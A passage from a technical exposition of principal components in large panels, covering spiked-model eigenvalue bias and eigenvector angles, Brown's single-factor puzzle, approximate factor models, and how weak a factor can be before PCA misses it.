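The bias always exceeds gamma, however large ℓ is. As a proportion of ℓ it equals γ/(ℓ − 1), so it matters little for a factor that dominates the panel. Because the formula is exact in the limit, an analyst who knows the noise variance can also invert it:

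ℓ = ½{λ̂₁ + 1 − γ + √[(λ̂₁ + 1 − γ)² − 4λ̂₁]}.

Inverting a sample root of 4.5 gives a population root of 3. The inversion works only for sample roots above b₊, and it isn't enough to correct a whole covariance matrix, because the sample eigenvectors are also wrong.

The threshold limits what one can learn from the largest root, but the full set of roots still contains some information about a spike below it. Johnstone and Paul describe a likelihood-ratio test, studied by Alexei Onatski and coauthors, that uses all the roots. Its power exceeds its significance level for every spike below the threshold and rises to one as the spike approaches the threshold. Such a test can suggest that a factor exists without locating it.

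### The angle of the leading eigenvector

For a spike above the threshold, the squared cosine of the angle θ between the sample and the true eigenvector tends to

cos²θ = [1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²] / [1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)].

At or below the threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between the first sample eigenvector and the true one tends to 0, so the two are at right angles in the limit. With γ = 1 and ℓ = 3, which is above the threshold, the formula gives a squared cosine of (3/4)/(3/2) = 0.5, or an angle of 45 degrees.

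| True root ℓ | Sample root, γ = 0.25 | Angle, γ = 0.25 | Sample root, γ = 1 | Angle, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 90° | 4.00 | 90° |
| 2 | 2.50 | 39° | 4.00 | 90° |
| 3 | 3.38 | 24° | 4.50 | 45° |
| 5 | 5.31 | 16° | 6.25 | 30° |
| 10 | 10.28 | 10° | 11.11 | 19° |

The biased root and tilted eigenvector make a component look better in the sample than it is. In the 45-degree case, the first component has a variance of 4.5 in the data used to estimate its weights. On new data, the same weights give a variance of 1 + (ℓ − 1)cos²θ = 2, while the best possible weights would give 3. The component's squared correlation with the factor on new data is 0.50, compared with 0.67 for the true weights.

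Arthur Lu first proved that the sample eigenvector is inconsistent in this setting, after physicists had reached the same formula by non-rigorous methods. In *On Consistency and Sparsity for Principal Components Analysis in High Dimensions* (2009), Johnstone and Lu proposed a remedy, which is to discard variables with low sample variance before applying PCA to the rest. The estimate is then consistent if the true eigenvector is sparse, meaning that only a few of its weights differ appreciably from zero. A heartbeat trace may meet this condition after a suitable transformation, but factors in share returns often do not, as Johnstone and Paul point out, because a market-wide factor affects nearly every share.

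Without sparsity or a similar restriction, there is no obvious way to correct the direction of the estimated eigenvector. For normal data, the error is equally likely to point in any direction at right angles to the true eigenvector. Gamma and the corrected root therefore give the approximate size of the error but not its direction.

### The arrowhead matrix

The two formulas follow from a short argument that Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, introduced and Johnstone and Paul simplified. Choose coordinates so that the first variable is the true component, with variance ℓ, and the other N − 1 are noise with variance 1. Then rotate the noise variables so that they become their own sample principal components, with sample variances μ₂, …, μ_N. The noise part of the sample covariance matrix is now diagonal. The only other non-zero entries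 are s, the sample variance of the first variable, and b₂, …, b_N, its sample covariances with the rotated noise variables. The matrix has the shape of an arrowhead:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | b₂ | … | b_N |
| b₂ | μ₂ | | |
| ⋮ | | ⋱ | |
| b_N | | | μ_N |

Write an eigenvector as (1, c₂, …, c_N) and its eigenvalue as x. Row k of the eigenvector equation reads bₖ + μₖcₖ = xcₖ, so

cₖ = bₖ/(x − μₖ).

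This has the same form as the tilt in Anderson's theory, with sample roots in the denominator instead of population roots, and it is exact. Substituting it into the first row gives

x = s + Σₖ bₖ²/(x − μₖ).

For large T, s is close to ℓ. Given the noise, each bₖ has mean zero and variance ℓμₖ/T, so each term of the sum is of order 1/T. With N fixed, the sum vanishes and x tends to ℓ, which is the classical result. With N proportional to T there are about γT terms, and the sum tends to a constant:

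x = ℓ + γℓ·A(x),

where A(x) is the average of μ/(x − μ) when μ follows the Marchenko-Pastur distribution.

For γ = 1 the average is A(x) = ½[x − 2 − √(x(x − 4))]. The value x = 4.5 solves the equation when ℓ = 3, because A(4.5) = ½(2.5 − 1.5) = 0.5 and the right-hand side is 3 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5.

The threshold also follows from the same equation. A root separate from the noise must have x above 4. In that range A(x) is largest at the edge, where it equals 1, so the right-hand side never exceeds 2ℓ. If ℓ is below 2, the right-hand side is always below 4 and no separate root exists. For general γ, A equals 1/√γ at the edge, and a separate root requires ℓ > 1 + √γ. Above the threshold the solution has A(x) = 1/(ℓ − 1), which gives the bias formula.

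For the eigenvector, the squared tangent of the angle is the sum of the cₖ². In the limit this is γℓ times the average of μ/(x − μ)². One can find that average without another integral by differentiating both sides of A(x) = 1/(ℓ − 1) with respect to ℓ. Since x = ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1) has derivative 1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)², the result is

tan²θ = γℓ / [(ℓ − 1)² − γ].

With γ = 1 and ℓ = 3 this is 3/3 = 1, which again gives 45 degrees. As ℓ falls towards 1 + √γ, the denominator goes to zero and the angle goes to 90 degrees. Converting the tangent to a cosine gives the formula in the previous section.

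### Anderson's theory as the small-gamma case

In Anderson's theory, the lean of the first eigenvector towards one noise direction has variance ℓ/[(ℓ − 1)²T]. Adding this over N − 1 noise directions gives, in the proportional limit,

γℓ/(ℓ − 1)².

Subtracting the squared cosine from 1 gives the exact limit of the squared sine:

sin²θ = [γℓ/(ℓ − 1)²] / [1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)].

The exact value is Anderson's sum divided by 1 + γ/(ℓ − 1). With N = 10, T = 200 and ℓ = 3, γ is 0.05 and the divisor is 1.025, so the old theory is nearly exact. With γ = 1 and the same ℓ, the sum is 0.75 and the divisor is 1.5, so the exact value is 0.5. At the threshold, Anderson's sum is 1 + √γ, which is impossible for a squared sine because it exceeds 1. The divisor is also 1 + √γ there, so the exact value is 1.

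The sample eigenvector can be far from the population eigenvector even if it tilts only slightly toward each of the other population eigenvectors. With ℓ = 3 and N = T = 200, Anderson's standard deviation for each tilt is 3.5 degrees, but the 199 tilts are at right angles to one another and together turn the eigenvector by 45 degrees. An analyst who checks the standard error of each weight separately would not notice this rotation.

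The bias in the root has a similar explanation. The largest term that the classical derivation drops averages ℓ/[(ℓ − 1)T] for each noise direction. The sum over all of them is γℓ/(ℓ − 1), which is the whole bias. Nadler showed that this remains true if the noise roots differ. For a large enough spike, the sample root tends to

ℓ + (1/T) Σₖ ℓλₖ/(ℓ − λₖ),

where the λₖ are the population noise roots. This version suits economic panels better, since the idiosyncratic terms of different series rarely have equal variances. The position of the threshold then depends on the whole distribution of noise roots. In a wide panel, greater dispersion among them raises it.

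### How sharp the threshold is in a finite sample

In a real panel, the first component becomes increasingly likely to be noise over a range of ℓ, rather than at an exact threshold, but the change can still be abrupt in a single sample. Nadler simulated 600 variables with ℓ = 5 and raised the number of observations. The first sample eigenvector gradually moved towards the true direction, but around T = 77 a noise root briefly exceeded the spike's root. The cosine between the eigenvector and the true direction dropped sharply, then returned to about 0.5 as the number of observations increased further.

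The limiting formulas indicate why. At T = 77, gamma is 7.8 and the threshold is 3.8, so a spike of 5 is above it, but the sample root should be near 14.7, less than one standard error (0.58) above the edge of the noise at 14.4. Forecasters who re-estimate their factors every month could see a similar jump in the first component after adding a few observations, even if the economy hasn't changed.

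This also limits the bootstrap, which did better than normal-theory standard errors in Zhang and Tong's five-variable simulations. If the spike is weak, the largest root may come from the spike in some bootstrap samples and from noise in others, so the spread across samples mixes estimates of two different roots. Johnstone and Paul cite El Karoui and Purdom, who found that standard bootstrap methods fail in the proportional limit but are as accurate as usual when the spikes are much larger than the noise roots.

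### Brown's puzzle of the single factor

In 1989 Stephen Brown published a simulation that cast doubt on using PCA to count the factors in share returns. Earlier studies had found one dominant eigenvalue, whose component resembled an equally weighted market index. Brown showed that an economy with several equally important factors could produce the same evidence.

The simulated return on security i in period t was

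Rᵢₜ = bᵢ₁f₁ₜ + bᵢ₂f₂ₜ + bᵢ₃f₃ₜ + bᵢ₄f₄ₜ + eᵢₜ,

with four independent factors of equal variance. All the loadings came from one normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The factors had a standard deviation of 0.01257 and the idiosyncratic terms one of 0.0671, values calibrated to the New York Stock Exchange. There were 80 periods and between 50 and 200 securities.

Part of the explanation is rotation. Since every security has a loading close to 1 on every factor, the sum of the four factors moves all the securities together, and an equally weighted index measures this sum. The other three factor directions affect returns only through the small differences between loadings. Even the population covariance matrix therefore has one large root and three small ones. With 200 securities, in units of the idiosyncratic variance, the first root is 29.1 and the other three are 1.07.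 The remaining 196 are exactly 1, so someone who knew the population matrix could still count four factors.

Harding (2008), in *Explaining the single factor bias of arbitrage pricing models in finite samples*, used the proportional-limit formulas to show why a sample does not allow this. With 200 securities and 80 periods, gamma is 2.5. The threshold is 1 + √2.5 = 2.58, far above 1.07, and the noise roots extend to 6.7, so the three smaller factors cannot be distinguished among the largest sample roots. The first root is biased upwards from 29.1 to about 31.7. An analyst sees one root far above a continuous run of others, concludes that there is only one factor, and somewhat overestimates its importance.

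A realistic amount of extra data would not have helped. With these parameters and 80 periods, the three smaller roots reach the threshold only at about 100,000 securities. With 200 securities, they need about 40,600 periods. But the result depends heavily on how much the loadings vary. In the 2006 survey, Johnstone illustrates the effect with loadings that have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The smaller roots are then 2.1 at 200 securities, not far below the threshold, and reach it at about 400.

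All four of Brown's factors are strong, but strength is defined in the limit as the number of securities goes to infinity, and a panel of 200 can be far from that limit. In a panel with equal noise variances, a more direct check is to compare ℓ with 1 + √γ. For a factor with unit variance, ℓ exceeds this threshold when the average squared loading divided by the noise variance exceeds 1/√(NT).

Under Harding's explanation, we should expect a single dominant sample root both in Brown's four-factor economy and in an economy with one factor, so we cannot use this evidence to tell whether share returns have four factors or one.

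### What survives without normality

Most of the limits hold without normality, but they require moderate tails and a good deal of independence. The Marchenko-Pastur law needs only independent, standardised noise entries and a mild condition that stops a few entries from dominating. If the entries are identically distributed, the largest noise root converges to the edge (1 + √γ)² if and only if the entries have mean zero and a finite fourth moment.

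Johnstone and Paul review extensions of the spike results to non-normal data. Baik and Silverstein obtained the threshold and the limits of the leading sample eigenvalues assuming only finite fourth moments, and Bai and Yao extended the normal limit distributions that hold above the threshold. The Tracy-Widom law also holds for non-normal noise, although the proofs that require only the noise's mean and variance to match the normal's assume tails that fall off at least exponentially. With such tails, the error in a spiked eigenvector is still spread over many small weights.

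When the noise has very heavy tails, the largest roots no longer follow the Tracy-Widom law. For Cauchy noise, which has no finite variance, they must be divided by N²T² to have a limit, and that limit is a Poisson process. Daily share returns have lighter tails, but if their fourth moments are infinite, a single crash can produce a root beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. On a turbulent day the returns on all shares become more variable, so their idiosyncratic terms are not independent even if they are uncorrelated. The theorems for independent entries cover neither this case nor the elliptical distributions behind the kurtosis corrections to Anderson's formulas. They also do not cover dependence over time, and Johnstone and Paul noted in 2018 that theory for time series in the proportional limit had only recently begun to develop. For a macroeconomic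 panel, the edge and the threshold are therefore better used as rough guides than as critical values.

Standardising the variables causes less trouble. Morales-Jimenez and colleagues found that the leading roots and eigenvectors of a sample correlation matrix have the same first-order limits as those of a covariance matrix, provided that ℓ denotes a root of the population correlation matrix. Standardising changes only the fluctuations around those limits.

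## Why can principal components still recover the factors in a large panel?

The errors persist in the proportional limit because the spike ℓ stays fixed while N grows. This is a demanding assumption for a factor model. With unit variances, ℓ − 1 is the sum of the squared loadings. If ℓ stays at 3 while a panel grows from 200 series to 2,000, the typical loading has to fall from 0.1 to 0.03. Economists usually assume instead that the factors are strong, so that another 200 series on output and jobs respond to the business cycle about as much as the first 200. Then ℓ grows with N, and principal components become accurate.

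### Eigenvalues that grow with the panel

This idea came from finance. Stephen Ross's arbitrage pricing theory, which relates the average returns on assets to their loadings on a few factors, assumed that idiosyncratic returns were uncorrelated across assets. Chamberlain and Rothschild (1982), in *Arbitrage, Factor Structure, and Mean-Variance Analysis on Large Asset Markets*, doubted that any large market met this condition with a usefully small number of factors. In one of their examples, a strict factor model needs more and more factors to account for the correlation as the list of assets grows, even though each asset's idiosyncratic return is correlated only with those of its neighbours in the list.

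They proposed the approximate factor model. In this section λᵢ again stands for the loading of series i, and Λ for the table of all loadings. If the factors are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the covariance matrix of the N series is

Σ = ΛΛ′ + Ω,

where Ω is the covariance matrix of the idiosyncratic terms. The model allows Ω to have any correlations that keep its largest eigenvalue below some fixed bound as N grows. In the example of the list, if each idiosyncratic return has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with each neighbour, no eigenvalue of Ω exceeds 2.

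Chamberlain and Rothschild proved that a market has an approximate structure with r factors exactly when r eigenvalues of Σ grow without bound and the others stay bounded, provided the smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero. Under such a structure, the other eigenvalues stay bounded because ΛΛ′ has rank r, so the (r + 1)th eigenvalue of Σ cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of Ω. Chamberlain and Rothschild also showed that the split into ΛΛ′ and Ω is unique, and that the eigenvectors of the r growing eigenvalues recover ΛΛ′ in the limit. Changing the units of the series alters the PCA weights in any given panel, but doesn't alter this limit if the scaling factors stay between fixed positive bounds.

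All this concerns the population covariance matrix, whereas a forecaster has only a sample matrix.

### A growing spike in the error formula

Take one factor with unit variance, independent idiosyncratic terms with unit variance, and an average squared loading of c. The spike is then ℓ = 1 + cN. Substituting this and γ = N/T into the formula for the angle between the sample and the true eigenvector gives

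sin²θ = [1 + 1/(cN)] / (1 + cT).

When cN and cT are both large, this is close to 1/(cT). The number of series drops out because each new series adds another loading to estimate. If the factor were observed, regressing each series on it would estimate the loading with error variance 1/T. Dividing this variance by the average squared loading again gives 1/(cT).

The next table compares a panel in which every loading is 0.1 with one in which the loadings shrink to keep ℓ at 3.

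| N | T | Angle, loadings fixed at 0.1 | Angle, ℓ fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 45° | 45° |
| 2,000 | 200 | 36° | 90° |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 13° | 45° |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 4° | 45° |

The original formula assumes a fixed ℓ, so the substitution is only a heuristic, but the theorems below confirm the rate. The leading root's bias stays close to gamma while the root grows like cN, so the bias as a proportion of the root also falls like 1/(cT).

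The error can be large even when the rate is good, because c may be tiny. For the three smaller factors in Brown's simulated economy, c is 0.00035 in units of the noise variance, so reducing 1/(cT) to 0.1 would take about 28,500 periods.

### Averaging across series

The error in the factor itself has a different source. Suppose that the loadings are known. A regression of one date's N values on the loadings gives

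F̂ₜ = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢₜ / Σᵢ λᵢ² = Fₜ + Σᵢ λᵢeᵢₜ / Σᵢ λᵢ².

The error in the estimated factor at date t is a weighted average of that date's idiosyncratic terms. If these are independent with unit variance, the error has variance 1/(cN), where c is the average squared loading. For a factor with a standard deviation of 1 and loadings of 0.5, the standard error is 0.2 with 100 series and 0.1 with 400. T does not appear in the formula because a longer history adds no information about the idiosyncratic shocks at date t. For the same reason, classical factor analysis with N fixed can estimate the loadings consistently but not the factors.

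The forecaster also has to estimate the loadings. Errors in the estimated loadings have little effect on the estimated factor, because they are nearly unrelated to the idiosyncratic terms of any one date and mostly cancel in the same average. Bai (2003), in *Inferential Theory for Factor Models of Large Dimensions*, simulated 2,000 panels for each of several sizes, drawing the loadings, factor and idiosyncratic terms from a standard normal distribution. With known loadings and c equal to 1, the correlation between the estimated and true factor would be √(N/(N + 1)), which is 0.981 for 25 series and 0.995 for 100. With estimated loadings and only 50 dates, the average correlations in the simulations were 0.978 and 0.995.

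Gregory Connor and Robert Korajczyk used the averaging argument in 1986 to estimate factors from many share returns over a short period. Their method, asymptotic principal components, takes the eigenvectors of the T × T matrix XX′/N. Entry (s, t) of this matrix is the average of xᵢₛxᵢₜ over all series, which measures how alike dates s and t are. As N grows with T fixed, the matrix tends to a part due to the factors plus an idiosyncratic part, which contains the limits of the averages of eᵢₛeᵢₜ. They assumed that these averages tend to zero when s ≠ t and to the same variance σ² when s = t, so the idiosyncratic part is σ² times the identity matrix. Adding it raises every eigenvalue by σ² and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so the leading eigenvectors span the factor space exactly in the limit.

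For results that also needed a long history, Connor and Korajczyk let N go to infinity first and T afterwards. A limit in this order describes panels with far more series than dates. They wrote that they would have preferred to let both grow together but knew of no straightforward way to do it.

### From consistency to standard errors

In 2002, Stock and Watson proved that the estimated factors are consistent, both at each date and on average over all dates, as N and T grow jointly at any relative speed. Their proof shows that the leading eigenvectors of the sample matrix behave like those of the common part alone. It assumes that every factor is strong and that the idiosyncratic terms are only weakly correlated.

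The theorem also covers the case where a forecaster extracts too many components. Under Stock and Watson's normalisation, the average square of each extra component tends to zero, whereas that of a strong factor tends to a positive constant. For independent noise with unit variance, the Marchenko-Pastur edge implies that an extra component's average square is at most about (1/√N + 1/√T)², or 0.02 when N and T are both 200.

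Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, showed that the squared error in the estimated factors, averaged over all dates, shrinks at least as fast as 1/min(N, T), up to a rotation. They needed this rate for their criteria for choosing the number of factors.

Bai then derived the limiting distributions. The last column of the table gives the approximate variances for a single factor of unit variance when the idiosyncratic terms are independent with variance σ². An entry such as √N in the second column means the error shrinks like 1/√N.

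| Estimate | Rate | Condition for the normal limit | Variance with one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor at date t | min(√N, T) | √N/T → 0 | σ²/(cN) |
| Loading of series i | min(√T, N) | √T/N → 0 | σ²/T |
| Common component λᵢFₜ | min(√N, √T) | N and T both grow | λᵢ²σ²/(cN) + Fₜ²σ²/T |

The first two variances are the same as in regressions where the loadings or the factors are known. The estimated common component combines the estimation errors in the factors and the loadings, so it converges at the slower of the rates √N and √T.

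Stock and Watson's complete series at the end of 1998 form a panel of 149 series and 480 months. In a panel of this size, assume that each loading is 0.5 and each idiosyncratic variance is 0.75, which makes the total variance of every series 1. The estimated factor then has a standard error of 0.14, and each estimated loading has a standard error of 0.04. The standard error of the estimated common component is 0.07 in a month when the factor is zero. It rises to 0.11 when the factor is two standard deviations from its mean, because the error in the loading is multiplied by the factor's value.

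These distributions describe the gap between the estimated factors and a sample-dependent rotation of the true ones. A wider panel does not help separate two strong factors. If their eigenvalues are c₁N and c₂N, the ratio that governs the mixing in Anderson's theory stays at c₁/c₂ however many series there are. Bai's limits for factors and loadings therefore require distinct eigenvalues, as Anderson's did, but the limit for the common component does not, since mixing leaves that component unchanged.

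### Four parts of the factor error

The rates follow from an expansion that is easiest to read with one factor. Let v be the largest eigenvalue of XX′/(NT). The eigenvector equation for date t is

F̂ₜ = (1/vT) Σₛ F̂ₛaₛₜ, where aₛₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢₛxᵢₜ.

The estimated factor at date t is thus a weighted sum of the estimates at all dates, with larger weights on dates that resemble t. Substituting xᵢₜ = λᵢFₜ + eᵢₜ turns the resemblance aₛₜ into a sum of products. The product of the two common components yields the true factor Fₜ times a constant, which is the one-factor version of the rotation. The other three products make up the error. Bai splits the product of the idiosyncratic terms into its expected value and a random deviation, so the error has four parts.

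| Part of the error | What multiplies F̂ₛ in the sum | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Expected overlap | Expected value of the average eᵢₛeᵢₜ | 1/√(T·min(N, T)) |
| Chance overlap | Average eᵢₛeᵢₜ minus its expected value | 1/√(N·min(N, T)) |
| Averaging error at date t | Fₛ times the average λᵢeᵢₜ | 1/√N |
| Averaging errors at other dates | Fₜ times the average λᵢeᵢₛ | 1/√(N·min(N, T)) |

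The expected overlap comes from the persistence and variance of the idiosyncratic terms. If idiosyncratic shocks last several months, neighbouring months look alike for reasons unrelated to the factor, which pulls their factor estimates towards each other. Each month's idiosyncratic terms also overlap with themselves, so when their variance changes over time, the estimates exaggerate the factor more in turbulent months than in calm ones.

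The chance overlap arises when the idiosyncratic shocks at two dates happen to be correlated across series. This overlap shrinks as N grows and partly cancels in the sum over dates.

The averaging error at date t is the same as in the regression with known loadings. Every term in the sum over s contains the same average of λᵢeᵢₜ, so a longer history cannot reduce this error. It dominates whenever √N is small relative to T, and the central limit theorem across series makes it normal. The averaging errors at other dates also enter because those dates help determine F̂ₜ, but they largely cancel because they differ from date to date and are nearly unrelated to the factor.

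When N and T are both 200, the averaging error at date t is of order 0.07 and the other three parts are of order 0.005.

Bai's simulations show the expected effect of overlap when N is very large relative to T. With 50 dates, the actual spread of the factor error was 1.15 times the estimated standard error for 100 series and 1.25 times for 1,000. The idiosyncratic terms in those simulations were independent over time with constant variance, so only the self-overlap remained. It stretched the whole estimated factor by about 2 per cent, which is small relative to the standard error of 0.1 with 100 series but not relative to the 0.03 with 1,000. A uniform stretch makes no difference to a regression on the factor. Bai proved that under these conditions the estimated factor converges at rate √N without any restriction on N relative to T, if the stretch is counted as part of the rotation.

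Bai and Ng (2023), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, tightened the 2002 bound on the average squared factor error from order 1/N + 1/T to order 1/N + 1/T² for strong factors. Their proof treats all the idiosyncratic overlaps together as the matrix ee′ and assumes that its largest eigenvalue is of order max(N, T), as random matrix theory implies for independent noise. Dividing this eigenvalue by NT leaves an error of order 1/N or 1/T, whichever is larger, and squaring that error produces the 1/T² term. The paper also gives a bound of order 1/T + 1/N² for the average squared error in the loadings and extends the theory to weaker loadings.

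The improvement matters for panels with many series and few periods. With 10,000 shares and 100 months, the old bound is of order 0.01 and the new one of order 0.0002. With 149 series and 480 months, the two bounds are of order 0.009 and 0.007.

### How much correlation the averaging tolerates

If all the loadings are 1, the factor error is essentially the simple average of the idiosyncratic terms. Its variance is

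(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cov(eᵢₜ, eⱼₜ),

which is the average row sum of Ω divided by N. The error falls like 1/N if the average row sum stays bounded. Bai and Ng assumed in 2002 that it does, with absolute values in place of the covariances so that positive and negative ones cannot offset each other. For the limiting distributions, Bai required a bound on the row sum of every single series, which also bounds the largest eigenvalue of Ω and so satisfies Chamberlain and Rothschild's condition.

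Suppose the series come in groups of ten, with an idiosyncratic correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups. Each row of the idiosyncratic correlation matrix then sums to 5.5, so 200 such series reduce the error about as much as 36 independent ones. The error is larger than with 200 independent series, but it still falls like 1/N as the number of groups grows. A correlation of only 0.01 between every pair of series violates the assumption, because the row sum keeps growing with N, from 3 with 200 series to 21 with 2,000. Such a correlation is equivalent to another factor with loadings of 0.1.

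The theory similarly limits dependence over time. The average covariances between any one date's idiosyncratic terms and those of all other dates must have a bounded sum. Idiosyncratic terms that carry over nine tenths of their value each month satisfy this condition, but random walks do not.

Bai and Ng (2002), like Bai, also restricted the tails by assuming that the idiosyncratic terms have finite eighth moments, which is doubtful for daily share returns. The factors need only finite fourth moments. In *High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models with Score-Driven Dynamics*, Barigozzi and D'Innocenzo (2026) extract factors by principal components and then model how the factors' means or variances change over time. Their conditions allow t-distributed shocks with slightly more than four degrees of freedom.

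Near-duplicate series are a more common problem in macroeconomic panels. For example, a compiler might start with 50 series that have loadings of 1 and independent idiosyncratic terms of variance 1, then add regional versions of a single price index. The regional series also have loadings of 1 and idiosyncratic variances of 1, but their idiosyncratic terms have pairwise correlations of 0.9. The table shows the squared correlation between the first principal component and the factor, computed from the true covariance matrix to exclude sampling error.

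| Series added to the original 50 | Added series independent | Added series near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.957 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 0.750 |
| 150 | 0.995 | 0.611 |

The near-duplicates share two sources of movement, the factor and the price index's own shocks. PCA chooses weights that maximize variance, so it gives these series more than their share of the weight. When there are 150 of them, they make up 75 per cent of the panel but receive 84 per cent of the weight, and their common shocks do not average out. The largest eigenvalue of Ω is then 135, not far below the factor's contribution of 200.

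Whether the price shocks count as idiosyncratic depends on how the panel would grow. If the compiler added thousands of unrelated series, the 150 price indexes would eventually stop mattering, but if three quarters of all new series were further versions of the same index, its shocks would be a second strong factor. Barigozzi and D'Innocenzo note that the common and idiosyncratic parts of an approximate factor model can be separated only as N grows. With the current 200 series, a forecaster who keeps two components can recover the factor with a squared correlation of 0.981, almost exactly the same as with the original 50 series.

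## How weak can a factor be before principal components miss it?

Suppose that a factor has unit variance and that the sum of its squared loadings grows like N^α. A strong factor has α = 1, and a spike that stays fixed as the panel grows has α = 0. For factors in between, adding series increases the sum, but less than proportionally.

With 120 series and α = 0.5, the summed squared loadings are about √120, or 11, if the constant of proportionality is 1. This could mean that 11 series have loadings of 1 and the other 109 have loadings of zero, or that all 120 have loadings of 0.30. If the idiosyncratic terms are independent with unit variance and the loadings are known, the estimated factor has a standard error of 0.30 at each date in both panels, the same as from averaging 11 series with loadings of 1. If all 120 loadings were 1, the standard error would be 0.09. Doubling N to 240 raises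 the equivalent number of series only from 11 to 15.5.

### Factors of bounded strength

Onatski (2007), in *Asymptotics of the principal components estimator of large factor models*, a working paper whose published version appeared in 2012, studied the case α = 0 in the proportional limit. Let d be the summed squared loadings divided by the idiosyncratic variance, so that the spike is ℓ = 1 + d. If d exceeds √γ, the spiked-model threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true factor, each taken as a list of T values, tends to

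(d² − γ) / [d(d + 1)].

The earlier formula for the loadings, written in terms of d, has d(d + γ) in the denominator instead, so in a panel with more series than dates, principal components estimate the factor more accurately than its loadings. At or below the threshold, the estimated factor points in a random direction. These results assume independent normal noise with equal variances, but the factors can be persistent or non-normal.

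The angle does not shrink as the panel grows, because PCA always mixes the factor with chance patterns in the idiosyncratic terms. If γ = 1 and d = 2, the estimate at each date is 0.71 times the true factor plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.71.

Adding series can make the estimated factor less accurate. In a panel of 100 series and 100 dates with d = 2, the squared correlation between the estimated and the true factor is about 0.50. Adding 100 series that do not respond to the factor leaves d at 2 but doubles gamma, and the squared correlation falls to 0.33. With 300 such series added, gamma is 4, the factor is at the threshold, and the estimate is useless. Onatski connects this trade-off with a 2006 study by Boivin and Ng, which found empirically that more data do not always improve the estimates.

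He tested the formulas on simulated panels of only 40 series and 20 dates, where the threshold for d is √2. One experiment used a single persistent factor and 1,000 panels for each value of d from 0.1 to 20. The formula came reasonably close to the average coefficient from regressing the estimated factor on the true one, and very close when the panels had 200 series and 100 dates. But near the threshold, it greatly overstated the spread of the coefficient.

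Another experiment compared three theories of the loadings. Its two factors had d equal to 14.1 and 2.8, and two series together accounted for two thirds of each factor's summed squared loadings. The table shows how many of the simulated estimates fell inside regions meant to contain 95 per cent of them.

| Pair of loadings | Onatski's theory | N fixed | Strong factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger factor, two most exposed series | 90% | 63% | 64% |
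| Weaker factor, two most exposed series | 84% | 23% | 47% |
| Stronger factor, two ordinary series | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Weaker factor, two ordinary series | 93% | 98% | 94% |

The older theories fail for the series that matter most to the factor. They fail even when the factor is at ten times the threshold, though much less badly. All three theories are adequate for ordinary series, so an analyst who checked only typical loadings would see little wrong.

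### Between bounded and strong

For any α above 0, principal components can recover the factors, given enough dates. Bai and Ng use the same bound on the noise matrix ee′ as for strong factors, but divide by N^α·T instead of NT, so that the factors' eigenvalues settle at positive constants. The noise is then of order N^(1−α)/T or 1/N^α, whichever is larger, and the factors dominate in the limit if N^(1−α)/T tends to zero. The same calculation gives a bound on the squared error in the estimated factors, averaged over dates, of order

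1/N^α + (N^(1−α)/T)².

For N = 120 and α = 0.5, the first term is 0.09. The second is 0.0005 with 480 months of data and 0.008 with 120 months. In a panel of ordinary length, most of the error therefore comes from averaging the equivalent of only 11 series.

Weak loadings affect the estimated common component less than the estimated factors. The common component's average squared error is of order 1/N + 1/T for every α above 0, the same as with strong factors. The factor's squared error, of order 1/N^α, is multiplied in each series by that series' squared loading, which averages on the order of N^α/N, so it contributes an average error of order 1/N. The error can be larger for a forecast target that depends on the weak factor more heavily than the typical series does.

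Results for a single date require a stronger factor. The errors in the estimated loadings partly reflect the idiosyncratic terms from that date, so they do not average out completely. The bound on what remains contains a term of order N^((1−3α)/2), which vanishes only if α exceeds 1/3. For the estimate to be approximately normal, this remainder must also be small relative to the ordinary averaging error, which is of order N^(−α/2). Their ratio is N^(1/2−α), so α must exceed 1/2.

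| Aim | Strength | Condition on N and T |
|---|---|---|
| Factor space, on average over dates | α > 0 | N^(1−α)/T → 0 |
| Factor at a single date | α > 1/3 | N^(3(1−α)/2)/T → 0 |
| Normal limits for factors and loadings | α > 1/2 | √T/N^α, N^(1−α)/√T and N^(3/2−α)/T → 0 |

If N and T grow in proportion, the conditions in the middle column imply those in the last column. The usual standard errors remain valid when α is above 1/2, and computing them does not require knowing α.

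When factors differ in strength, the weakest one determines whether PCA recovers the whole factor space. But each estimated factor converges at its own rate, N^(αₖ/2) for a factor of strength αₖ, so the strongest can be accurate even when the weakest is poor. A forecaster who uses only the k strongest estimated factors, and wants to treat them as observed in the regression, needs only those k to have strength above 1/2.

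Other authors place the limit higher, partly because they require a stronger form of convergence. Simon Freyaldenhoven found in 2022 that consistency requires α above 1/2, but he defined consistency as convergence to one particular factor. Bai and Ng require only convergence to some rotation of the factors, which is enough for a forecast that uses them all. Yoshimasa Uematsu and Takashi Yamagata studied a penalised estimator that shrinks small loadings to zero, and their error bound also restricts how much the factors may differ in strength.

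In a panel of a given size, principal components estimate a factor less accurately as it weakens, but the accuracy doesn't drop suddenly at any of these limits. The next table sets N = 120 and d = N^α in Onatski's formula. This is a heuristic, since he derived the formula for a fixed d.

| α | Equivalent number of series | Squared correlation with true factor, T = 480 | Same, T = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
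| 1 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 36 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.33 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 |

Accuracy declines smoothly as α falls through 1/2 and 1/3. The constant of proportionality matters as much as the exponent. If the responding series have loadings of 0.5 and idiosyncratic variances of 0.75, d is a third as large. With 480 dates and α = 0.5, this lowers the squared correlation from 0.91 to 0.77.

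### Where weak factors come from

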